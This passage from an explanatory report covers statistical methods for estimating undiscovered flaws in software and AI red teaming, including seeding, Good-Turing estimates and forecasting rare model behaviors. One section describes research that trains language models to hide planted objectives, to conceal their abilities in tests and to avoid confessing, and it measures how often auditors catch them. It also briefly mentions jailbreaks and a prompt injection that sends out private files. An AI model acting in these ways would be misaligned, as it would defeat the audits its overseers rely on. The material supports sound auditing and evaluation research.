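Theodoro could check the estimates because a separate ledger recorded every action. Testers can set up a similar check for vulnerabilities by planting flaws themselves or using flaws that have already been found. Either way, they know how many flaws are in the set, so they can calculate the share found instead of estimating it. But they usually want to know the share of all flaws found, and the known flaws may not be representative of the rest.

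### The seeding estimate

In fault seeding, engineers plant flaws in a system. Suppose a team plants 20 flaws and gives the system to testers who don't know where the flaws are. The testers find 15 of the planted flaws and 9 flaws that the team didn't plant.

1. The testers found 15 of the 20 planted flaws, or 75%.
2. If natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers also found about 75% of the natural flaws.
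3. The number of natural flaws is therefore about 9/0.75 = 12.
4. About three natural flaws are still undiscovered.

The general formula is

estimate of natural total = natural flaws found × (flaws planted / planted flaws found).

This is capture-recapture with the planted flaws in place of the marked frogs.

With only 20 planted flaws, the estimate is rough. Finding 15 of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%, which would put the total number of natural flaws between 10 and 18. If the testers had found 150 of 200 planted flaws, the range would be about 11 to 13. Neither range accounts for chance in how many natural flaws the testers found. Some of the nine they reported could also be false positives, and if three were, the estimate should have been 8.

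### When natural flaws are harder to find

The estimate is wrong if natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones. On average it comes to roughly

true natural total × (share of natural flaws found / share of planted flaws found).

Suppose that there are 31 natural flaws, and that each testing session has a 2% chance of revealing any given planted flaw and a 0.5% chance of revealing any given natural one.

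| Sessions | Planted flaws found | Natural flaws found | Estimated natural total | True share of natural flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 75% | 9 | 12 | 29% |
| 200 | 98% | 20 | 20 | 63% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 28 | 28 | 92% |

After 69 sessions, the testers have the same results as in the first example and reach the same estimate of 12, but they have missed 22 natural flaws instead of 3.

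Testers can notice the problem because the estimate climbs as testing continues. If natural and planted flaws were equally easy to find, the estimate would vary by chance around a steady value. But a steady estimate is only weak evidence that they are equally easy to find, because flaws that testers have almost no chance of finding wouldn't change it.

Natural flaws will often be harder to find than planted ones, partly because the planted set leaves out any kind of flaw that nobody has thought of. Natural flaws have also survived any earlier testing. But if a team hides its planted flaws very carefully, the estimate can be too high instead.

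### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, planted many flaws in open-source software for its AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built AI systems that searched the software for vulnerabilities and repaired them without human help. The targets were ordinary programs, not AI models.

In the 2024 semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, about 40 systems searched modified versions of five programs, including the Linux kernel. Together they found 22 planted vulnerabilities and one real bug, in the SQLite3 database (DARPA, 2024). DARPA later gave the share found as 37%, which is consistent with 22 of the 59 semifinal challenges listed in its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. In the final, seven systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities, or 86%, and 18 real ones (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025).

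| | Planted | Planted flaws found | Share found | Real flaws found | Seeding estimate of real flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 semifinal | 59 | 22 | 37% | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 final | 63 | 54 | 86% | 18 | 21 |

The estimates in the last column come from applying the seeding formula to DARPA's counts, and DARPA didn't publish them. The first estimate, three real flaws in five large programs, is hard to believe given that a single model found 116 in the Windows kernel study.

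The estimate for the final is probably too low as well, because many of the planted flaws were easy to find. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary fuzzer on the final's programs for up to six hours at a time, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The organizers had meant some of these flaws to be easy, because the challenges containing them tested how well systems repaired flaws and recognized duplicates. The programs came from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Where that service had been running for some time, it would already have exposed most of the natural flaws that a fuzzer finds easily, but the planted ones were new.

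The planted and real flaws also differed in programming language. Most of the planted flaws were in C, while 12 of the 18 real ones were in Java. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java, so a separate seeding estimate for each language would have been more reliable than one for the whole competition.

Better technology explains only part of the rise from 37% to 86%. Only the top seven teams reached the final, the organizers planted different flaws, and each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The 86% is also a combined figure for all seven systems. Zhang and colleagues found that the second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through, so the competition measured reliability as well as skill at finding flaws.

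Even when vulnerabilities are planted, the reported total can be wrong. DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted vulnerabilities, which put the share found at 77%, and later corrected the total to 63. In the corrected announcement, DARPA also says that teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified, but the 43 they patched are 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found.

### Hidden behaviors planted in language models

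Researchers can plant a flaw in a language model by training it to behave in some unwanted way. They then ask auditors to find the behavior without telling them what it is.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues had four human teams audit a model with a hidden objective. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same model to an AI agent, which could chat with it, search its training data and examine its internal workings. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this model to develop the agent.

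Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with each test model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. It found them by flagging many conversations, which a person then had to review.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviors, such as excessive flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to admit to it. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might find more. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

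With ordinary chat access, the agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of its audits. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining a model's internal workings helped on some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

These percentages average the chance that a single audit finds a behavior, which varied widely between behaviors. With chat access, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. On one model, it found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. If each audit had a 35.5% chance of finding any given behavior, 16 independent audits would almost certainly find it, but at a chance of 1 in 16 per audit, they would miss it about 36% of the time.

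The method of planting also matters. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviors in two ways, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest combination and 22.2% on the hardest. If an auditor had also found five natural behaviors, the seeding estimate of the natural total would be about 10 using the first figure and about 23 using the second, although the planted behaviors were the same.

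The scoring was generous, because the agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. In a real audit, someone would have to investigate the wrong guesses too. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, measured false alarms by including models with nothing to find. They gave a team of three or four auditors five models, two of which they had trained to hide their abilities in tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one of the two but had also wrongly flagged all three ordinary models, so they had found 50% of the planted flaws but classified only one of the five models correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

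A newer method can detect behaviors that conversation doesn't reveal, but the auditor has to suspect the behavior first. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared five models that had hidden behaviors with five that didn't. The researchers tried ten ways of coaxing the behavior out, and none of them distinguished the two groups. They then trained a small part of each model on examples of the suspected behavior, and the models that already had it learned it faster.

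The method also worked on behaviors that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found that one of Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes claimed to have run code that it hadn't. For this behavior, training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% of the effect of full training. The same training had no effect for two behaviors that the search had not found. But Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, and because it tests one suspected behavior at a time, it can't count behaviors that nobody suspects.

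Planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and recognizable part of a model, while a behavior that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Their models also kept any quirks they had before the planting, so an auditor could find a real problem and get no credit for it. Training doesn't always plant a behavior clearly, either. Kane and colleagues screened smaller AuditBench models for how clearly each showed its behavior, then tested their method on only seven. If a behavior hardly exists, an auditor who fails to find it hasn't missed much, but the failure still counts as a miss in the score.

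### When more flaws mean a smaller share found

The share found can also depend on how many flaws there are. *Beyond Single Bugs* measured this by having a language model rewrite real source files so that each contained one, three, five or nine flaws. Five models then had to list every type of flaw in each file, choosing from 25 common types. The table shows two models' results on C files. The number found per file is the share multiplied by the number of flaws.

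| Flaws per file | Qwen2.5-32B: share found | Qwen2.5-32B: found per file | Llama-3.3-70B: share found | Llama-3.3-70B: found per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.7 | 94% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.7 | 62% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 21% | 1.1 | 54% | 2.7 |
| 9 | 15% | 1.3 | 46% | 4.2 |

When files had nine times as many flaws, the Qwen model found less than twice as many. Nearly everything the models reported was correct, so their main problem was stopping too soon.

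Some of the decline could come from the test itself. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the five models under test, also planted the flaws. If it sometimes failed to insert all nine, the share found would fall even for a perfect tester. In Python, Llama's share rose instead, from 51% with one flaw to 59% with nine. In *MultiVulnBench*, a later version of the benchmark, Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues warn that files with certain numbers of flaws had too little variety in flaw types, which inflated the scores. This may explain part of the rise in Python. In the later version, every model listed all the flaws correctly in fewer than 10% of the nine-flaw files in every language.

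If testers tend to stop after a few finds, a share measured on files with one flaw will overstate the share found in files with many. The chance of finding one flaw would also depend on how many others there are, which the formula for the expected share found does not allow for. Seeding has a related problem, because planting 20 flaws in a program that has 12 could distract testers from the natural ones. The seeding estimate would still work if this affected planted and natural flaws equally, but the testers might have found a larger share of the 12 if nobody had planted anything.

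The models in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models can also stop too soon, but the evidence is less direct. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test with 117 serious vulnerabilities from 40 audits of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. OpenAI observed that agents sometimes stopped searching after finding a single flaw.

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, tested recent coding agents on ordinary bugs in 20 software projects. When they asked an agent to check a whole project, it reported only a handful of bugs and found less than 1% of the known ones. Dividing the project into small groups of files and starting a new session for each raised the share roughly tenfold. The agent's tendency to stop early may not fully explain the difference, because it also gave each file more attention in the new sessions. Even so, a tester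 who wants a thorough search should divide up the work.

### Reference sets made from earlier findings

Planting flaws takes work, so many benchmarks instead use a reference set, a list of flaws already found. The share of flaws the AI finds then depends on who made the list.

The reference list in Snyk's benchmark was the 44 flaws that Snyk's own tool had reported, so the tool automatically scored 100%. The best AI model found 81% of those flaws, but any flaws the tool missed don't affect this figure. Tal and colleagues acknowledge this and call the list "circular if treated as a universal truth set."

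The list probably omitted an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker tamper with database commands, in one application. The models reported it in all 25 runs, but Snyk's tool had not, so the scoring treated it as an error. If it is real and the list should have had 45 flaws, the tool found 98% of them. In another application, the models also reported an SQL injection in all 25 runs, but they were wrong because the code never sent the command to a database. Someone therefore has to examine the code to confirm that a flaw is real, even when the models report it consistently.

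The models often found one example of a flaw and missed others like it elsewhere in the application, while Snyk's tool was better at listing every instance. Some of these misses didn't show in the scores because a model got credit for naming the right type of flaw, even in the wrong place. For a future version, Tal and colleagues plan to add a reference set that doesn't depend on Snyk's findings.

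Using flaws from several sources reduces the dependence on one tool but doesn't remove it. For *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, two Airbnb researchers collected vulnerabilities that the company had confirmed and fixed. Each had to be present in the code just before the fix and absent just after it, a good check that the flaws were real. The best models had "discovery rates" of 57% when they reviewed the change that introduced a flaw and 69% when they searched the code that contained it.

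These rates are shares of 40 and 49 known flaws, so chance alone makes them uncertain by 12 to 15 percentage points either way. Because of how the company's sources look for flaws, the list also contained too many authorization problems, in which a program lets people do things they have no permission to do. The researchers adjusted the mix when they chose their test cases, but they could not add the flaws that all of the company's earlier testers had missed, which a new tester would be most useful for finding.

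Paina and colleagues show how much a new tester's findings can differ from the reference set, which in their study was the 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over 18 months. The best agent found 20.8% of these bugs, and at most 8.1% of any agent's reports matched one of them. Yet a panel of AI judges examined a sample of the unmatched reports and confirmed 84% of those on which it reached a verdict. Someone who relied on the reference set alone would have dismissed most of the real bugs as false positives. EVMbench has the same limitation, since OpenAI has no reliable way to tell whether an agent's findings outside the reference set are real.

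The agents in the PROBE study tended to find errors in arithmetic and comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed failures to handle some kinds of input. Even among bugs of the same type, the findings from repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. This suggests that the runs share blind spots, which distort capture-recapture estimates.

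## Estimating the chance of a new discovery without knowing the total

A team deciding whether to keep testing may not need to know the total number of critical flaws. It can instead estimate the chance that the next attempt will reveal a critical flaw it hasn't seen before. This requires only the team's own testing records, without planting flaws or comparing separate searches. But this chance is less informative than the share of flaws found, and red teaming violates several of the conditions the estimate depends on.

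### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed the standard method during the Second World War, while working on Germany's naval Enigma ciphers. It needs only the number of attempts, n, and the number of singletons, f1:

chance that the next attempt reveals something new ≈ f1/n.

A team with 8 singletons after 2,000 independent attempts would put the chance at 8/2,000, or 0.4%. The reasoning is simplest if each attempt reveals at most one flaw:

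1. Set aside one of the 2,000 attempts and treat the other 1,999 as the search so far.
2. The attempt set aside adds something new only if it revealed a flaw that none of the others did. That flaw is a singleton.
3. There are 8 singletons, so this is true of 8 of the 2,000 attempts.
4. If the next attempt is like the earlier ones, its chance of revealing something new is about 8 in 2,000.

The expected number of singletons after n attempts is Σ npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is the expected yield of the nth attempt. The next attempt has a slightly lower expected yield, so f1/n overestimates it by at most 1/n on average.

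The team doesn't need N because the chance of a new discovery depends on how often the undiscovered flaws would together turn up, not on how many there are. A low chance, like a low yield, therefore puts no upper limit on N. Forty flaws that each turn up once in 10,000 attempts would give a combined chance of 0.4%, and so would 4,000 flaws that each turn up once in a million.

*When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, illustrates the difference with a simplified version of Turing's problem. Each simulated message uses one of 17,576 three-letter groups as part of its key, and some groups are much more common than others. After 2,000 messages, the codebreakers had seen 1,009 groups, 802 of them only once, so the estimated chance that the next message would use a new group was 40.1%. In a further 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a new group. The codebreakers had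 seen less than 6% of the groups, but those groups accounted for about 60% of messages.

### From ciphers to software

Böhme brought the method to software testing as part of the comparison between flaws and species. In the image-library example, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 paths through the code were singletons. The next input therefore had an estimated chance of about 7 in a million of reaching a new path, which works out to one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million, or one new path every 15 minutes.

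The fuzzer never crashed the library, so there were no vulnerabilities to count. Böhme argues that the chance of finding a new path still puts a ceiling on the chance of finding a crash:

1. Divide each path into two classes, one for inputs that crash the program and one for inputs that don't.
2. If nothing has crashed, every crashing class is still undiscovered.
3. An input that causes a crash would therefore reveal a new class, so a crash can't be more likely than a new class.

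The ceiling covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate and crashes the monitoring software can recognize. It can also be much too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested the Good-Turing estimate on four programs in which a fuzzer could find bugs within a day. The estimate's average error ranged from 124 to 3,557 times the actual chance of finding a bug.

In other circumstances, the estimated ceiling can be too low. Suppose testers put all inputs that don't crash into a single class. After two such inputs and no crash, no class has been seen exactly once, so the estimate is zero, however likely a crash may be. The Good-Turing estimate is right on average only across all possible campaigns, including those that hit the crash exactly once, and a team that has seen no crash knows it isn't in one of those. The method therefore needs fine distinctions among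 harmless results, so that rare harmless results can stand in for rare dangerous ones. Paths through a program provide such distinctions, but there is no equally natural way to classify conversations with a language model.

### An upper bound that holds on average

In July 2026, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas applied the estimate to the decision of whether to release software. They asked what fraction of users would encounter a defect that testing missed if developers released it now. They treat each beta tester's report as a random draw from the population of users. Their estimate is f1/n, the fraction of reports that describe a defect nobody else reported, which they call a conservative upper bound.

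They argue that f1/n counts every singleton as evidence of undiscovered defects, although some singletons are fairly common defects that happened to turn up only once. This makes the estimate too high on average, but a particular estimate can still be too low. Their simulations, which use 20 equally likely defects, show how often the estimate is too low.

| Reports | Average estimate | Average true chance | Samples in which the estimate met or exceeded the truth |
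|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 reports, the supposed upper bound was too low in 47% of samples. The 89% in the last row is weak evidence that the bound is reliable, because with 100 reports testers find all 20 defects in about 89% of samples, and no estimate can be too low when the true chance of a new discovery is zero. In nearly all the other samples, one defect remains and the true chance is 5%, but the estimate will usually be 0% or 1%. The bound therefore tends to fail when defects remain.

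Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and suggest adding a margin for chance. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, provide one that works for any pool. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of a new discovery is no more than

f1/n + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/n).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With n = 2,000, the margin is 2.414 × √(4.38/2,000), or 11.3 percentage points. The team with 8 singletons could say only that its chance of a new discovery is below about 11.7%, which is 29 times its estimate of 0.4%. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so reducing it to 0.4 points would take about 1.6 million attempts. Approximate methods that use the observed counts give much narrower ranges, but they are less reliable when there are few singletons.

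Bubeck and colleagues instead used the bound to decide where to search next. They wanted to find dangerous failures in a power grid when several sources could suggest failures to simulate. Their algorithm estimates each source's chance of revealing something new, adds a margin that is larger for sources it has used less, and picks the source with the highest total. A red team could choose between attack programs in the same way. If one program has 2 singletons from 1,000 attempts and another has 3 from 200, the estimates are 0.2% and 1.5%. The second also has the larger margin, so the algorithm would pick it next. The proof that this strategy does well assumes that no two sources can find the same item, but the algorithm also performed well in experiments where they could.

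### When testers find nothing

If testers have found no critical flaws, there are no critical singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero. That is too optimistic, but a simple calculation gives an upper limit. Let p now be the chance that one attempt reveals any critical flaw.

1. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
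3. For large n, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

After 2,000 failures, the upper limit is 0.15% per attempt. If the true chance were higher, 2,000 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

The limit gives little reassurance when the system will face many more attempts than testers made. At a chance of 0.15%, another 2,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time, and a million attempts would produce around 1,500 successes. To support a limit of one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a success. The limit applies to all the critical flaws together, so it doesn't show whether there is one flaw or thousands.

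The bounty program that Cunningham and colleagues described shows why attempts need to be independent and representative. None of its 569,000 queries produced a full universal jailbreak, which would give an upper limit of about one in 190,000 per query if each query were an independent attempt. But people usually develop a jailbreak over many related queries, so there were far fewer than 569,000 independent attempts. The limit also would not apply to attempts like those of the experts who later broke the system.

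### Testers who learn

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that each attempt has the same chance of revealing a given flaw. Red teamers try to improve that chance as they go by building on whatever has worked so far. Suppose a team has 2 singletons after 2,000 attempts, for an estimate of 0.1%, and then discovers a technique that gives each attempt a 2% chance of revealing a new flaw. In the next 100 attempts it can expect 2 new flaws, but the estimate will rise only to about 0.2%, because it is calculated over all 2,100 attempts.

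In software testing, this bias can be severe. A "greybox" fuzzer adapts by keeping and varying useful inputs, while a "blackbox" fuzzer ignores the results of earlier tests. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially understate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who used them to decide when to stop might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. This finding is much less reassuring than Böhme's earlier conclusion that adaptation matters less as discoveries become rarer.

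The 2021 research also proposed two kinds of correction. A "reset" estimator counts singletons only in the period since the fuzzer last added an input to its collection, because the fuzzer's behavior is constant during that period. A "mean local" estimator makes a separate estimate for each input in the collection, then averages the estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer chooses each input to vary.

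Lee and Böhme later tested both corrections on eight programs, running each for 24 hours and repeating the test 20 times. The reset estimator was too low on every program, by a factor of at least 100 and typically about 2,600. The mean local estimator was too high, typically by a factor of about 70. Lee and Böhme's own version reduced this to a factor of about 33. Overestimating is the safer error because it leads to more testing, but a factor of 33 would turn a true 0.1% chance of a new discovery into an estimate of 3.3%.

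Human testers adapt in less regular ways than fuzzers, so correcting for what they learn would be harder. But a team can check whether its estimate is badly wrong. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that software testers, unlike ecologists, can measure the bias during a campaign by comparing predictions with what happens next. If the estimate is 0.4% per attempt, a team should expect at most about 4 new flaws in its next 1,000 attempts. If it finds 12, the testers have probably learned something that makes the old estimate useless. Finding 4 is weaker evidence that the estimate is sound, because the testers may not have had their next good idea yet.

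### Repeats, duplicates and discoveries that come together

The estimate also needs an accurate count of how often testers found each flaw. Suppose the team with 8 singletons also found 12 other flaws more than once. If it discards repeat encounters as duplicates, all 20 flaws look like singletons and the estimate rises from 0.4% to 1%. The 1% figure is the average yield over the whole campaign, which is normally higher than the current yield. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested their method on simulated data because public archives usually contain one report per defect, regardless of how many users encountered it.

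Retesting can cause the opposite error. A careful tester will rerun a jailbreak to confirm that it works. If the tester logs these runs as separate encounters, every confirmed flaw will have at least two and the estimate will fall to zero. The tester therefore has to log planned repeats separately from independent rediscoveries.

When one attempt can reveal several things at once, the Good-Turing formula estimates the expected number of new discoveries per attempt, which can be much higher than the chance of making any. In an example from Lee and Böhme, a fuzzer reaches an unfamiliar part of a program on its hundredth run and covers more than 1,000 new pieces of code. The number of singletons rises from 4 to 1,021 and the estimate f1/n from 0.04 to 10.21, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

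Their solution, adapted from earlier work by Ma and Chao, is to count the attempts that contain at least one singleton rather than the singletons themselves. In the example, this count rises only from 2 to 3, for an estimate of 3%. The change also worked well on real programs when the fuzzer didn't adapt. In one 24-hour run on the font library FreeType, 59 tests contained 425 singletons. When as many tests were run again as in the whole first run, 58 reached new code, so 59 was almost exactly right and 425 was about seven times too high.

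Red teams can make the same correction. If the 8 singletons came from only 3 attempts, perhaps because one successful jailbreak exposed several flaws, the chance that the next attempt reveals anything new is about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. The expected number of new flaws is still about 0.4 per hundred attempts. A team should say which of the two figures it is reporting.

### Whose next attempt?

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the next attempt by the same testers. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make this point about fuzzing, where the chance of finding a bug depends on how the fuzzer generates inputs, not on how people use the software. Their own figure applies to users because it is based on user reports.

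Suppose testers write only in English, while 10% of users write in languages in which a safeguard fails on 2% of queries. Users will trigger that failure on 0.2% of all queries, but the testers could send English prompts forever without seeing it, and their singletons contain no information about inputs they never try.

Attackers differ from testers even more, because they choose their next attempt instead of drawing it at random. An attacker who already knows a jailbreak can use it every time, even if testers would find it only once in a million attempts. The estimate is most useful for deciding whether the same testers should continue with the same methods, and is a much weaker measure of risk from attackers.

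### Predicting further ahead

Testers may also want to know how many new flaws they would find in a much longer campaign. Suppose they plan t times as many further attempts as they have already made. If each flaw's encounters follow a Poisson distribution, the expected number of new flaws is estimated by a series that Good and Toulmin published in 1956:

t × f1 − t² × f2 + t³ × f3 − …,

where f3 is the number of flaws found exactly three times, and so on. Take a team with 16 flaws, of which it has found 8 once, 4 twice, 2 three times, one four times and one five times. If it doubles its testing, t is 1 and the forecast is 8 − 4 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 6 new flaws. If it plans three times as many further attempts, t is 3 and the forecast is 204. One more encounter with the most familiar flaw, making six instead of five, would change the first forecast to 4 and the second to −768.

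The series becomes unstable when t is greater than 1 because the powers of t magnify chance variation in the later counts. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu showed in 2016 that reducing the weight of the later terms allows useful predictions for larger values of t, up to a limit proportional to the logarithm of n. They also proved that no method can do fundamentally better for every possible pool. Multiplying the sample size by ten therefore raises the limit on t by only a fixed amount. Böhme cites ecologists' advice to extrapolate to no more than twice the original sample size, which corresponds to t = 1.

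Methods that assume a particular shape for the discovery curve can forecast further ahead if the assumption is right. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, observed that the rate at which a fuzzer covers new code falls roughly along a straight line when rate and time are both plotted on logarithmic scales. They reduced the effect of adaptation by taking short stretches of a campaign, shuffling the tests within each, and estimating the rate from the shuffled data. They then extended the line to forecast later rates. On four of five programs, the error was at least ten times smaller than that of a standard ecological method, including in some forecasts up to three times the length of the campaign. That is still a short range for an AI developer, whose users may send millions of times as many queries as its testers.

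### Forecasting rare behavior at deployment scale

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast much further ahead by getting more information from each failed attempt. A query that fails once might succeed one time in a hundred or one in a billion. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and they forecast its highest value among all the queries in a large deployment.

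Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries, typically between 100 and 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in deployment.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability, p, for a specified harmful behavior.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities, convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare such high scores are.
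4. Extend the line to the rarest query expected in deployment, such as the worst of 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It implies that −ln p for the worst query falls by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of queries have a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by one-third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast threshold is 10^(−2.67) for the top 0.01% and 10^(−1.78) for the top 0.001%.

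| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

In this example, a developer who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no harmful answers. The forecast would still indicate that a larger deployment is likely to include a query that produces harmful answers fairly often.

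The main experiments used requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. For most tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would give one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. They then used small sets of queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

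The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The typical error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries. Many of the probabilities were extremely small, so even large relative errors were often tiny in absolute terms. The new method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases and the simpler one in 72%. A developer relying on an underestimate could wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

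A specific answer poorly represents all the ways a model could give dangerous help. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The typical error in forecasting the worst query fell to a factor of about 1.5, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would succeed more than half the time. This is better evidence for practical use, although a keyword can appear in an answer that wouldn't help anyone.

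They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 86%. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

The method can forecast further ahead than the Good-Toulmin series because it measures a probability for each query instead of recording a single success or failure, and because it assumes a shape for the tail. If the ten highest values don't yet follow that shape, the forecast can be badly wrong. Because it uses only ten values, the forecast also depends heavily on which queries were sampled.

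Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. The second assumption excludes much of what human red teamers do. The largest deployments in the experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test sets, while real ones can involve billions of queries. The researchers expect the method to extend to that scale but could not test this. Someone also has to specify the harmful behavior in advance, so the forecasts don't cover kinds of failure nobody has thought of. The forecasts also don't count distinct flaws.

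Later research has made the measurements more efficient but has not tested much longer forecasts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines a more efficient way of estimating each query's risk with the same branch of statistics. Its forecasting test split 7,725 reworded harmful requests into 30% for evaluation and 70% for a simulated deployment, so the deployment was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead changes the system under test, training AI agents so that their results on a small set of tasks better predict their worst case in deployment.

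Red teams could find rare failures faster by searching for them directly, but they would lose the information these forecasts need. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that such searches can show where and how a model fails without showing how likely the failure is for any specified set of prompts. A team that wants both faster discovery and forecasts could spend part of its budget on independent, randomly drawn attempts and let its testers adapt freely during the rest. It could then base a Good-Turing estimate or a 3/n limit on the random attempts only.

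## Why the pool changes during testing

The estimates so far mostly assume that the same flaws are present throughout the search. But developers usually change the system during that time by repairing what testers report, releasing updates and connecting it to new tools, and the testers also improve. N can therefore change while testers are still counting K, and the share found can be out of date by the time anyone publishes it.

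### Four causes of change

A fix removes a known flaw and sometimes related ones that nobody had found. But it can also introduce a new flaw, as Aas (2026) points out in an essay on AI and software security.

Updates add flaws and replace others. New code brings mistakes with it. Retraining a language model can change its answers to almost any prompt, so some jailbreaks stop working and some that used to fail start to work.

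The pool can also grow when a system gains tools, data sources or permissions. Suppose an assistant that could only draft emails gets permission to send them. A prompt injection that used to produce a misleading draft can now send private files to an attacker. The weakness is the same, but its consequences may now pass the severity threshold, adding to the number of critical flaws. Similarly, in ordinary software, *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter's study of the OpenBSD operating system, points out that adding a security feature increases the amount of security-critical code, and perhaps the number of reportable flaws, even if the code is no worse than before. Safeguards that limit the damage from a flaw can shrink the pool by taking the flaw below the threshold without removing it.

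Finally, N rises when better testers bring more flaws within reach, even if nobody has touched the system.

### A pool that refills

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, describes software that developers update continuously. Let U be the number of undiscovered flaws. Its rate of change is

dU/dt = η − d − χ,

where η is the rate at which developers introduce flaws, d is the rate at which testers discover them, and χ is the rate at which undiscovered flaws disappear for other reasons, such as when developers delete or rewrite old code. Discovery is proportional to what is left:

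d = λU,

where λ depends on the testers' effort and ability. If η and χ are both zero, U shrinks exponentially and the model gives the Goel-Okumoto discovery curve. If developers keep introducing flaws, U moves toward the level at which gains and losses balance:

U = (η − χ)/λ.

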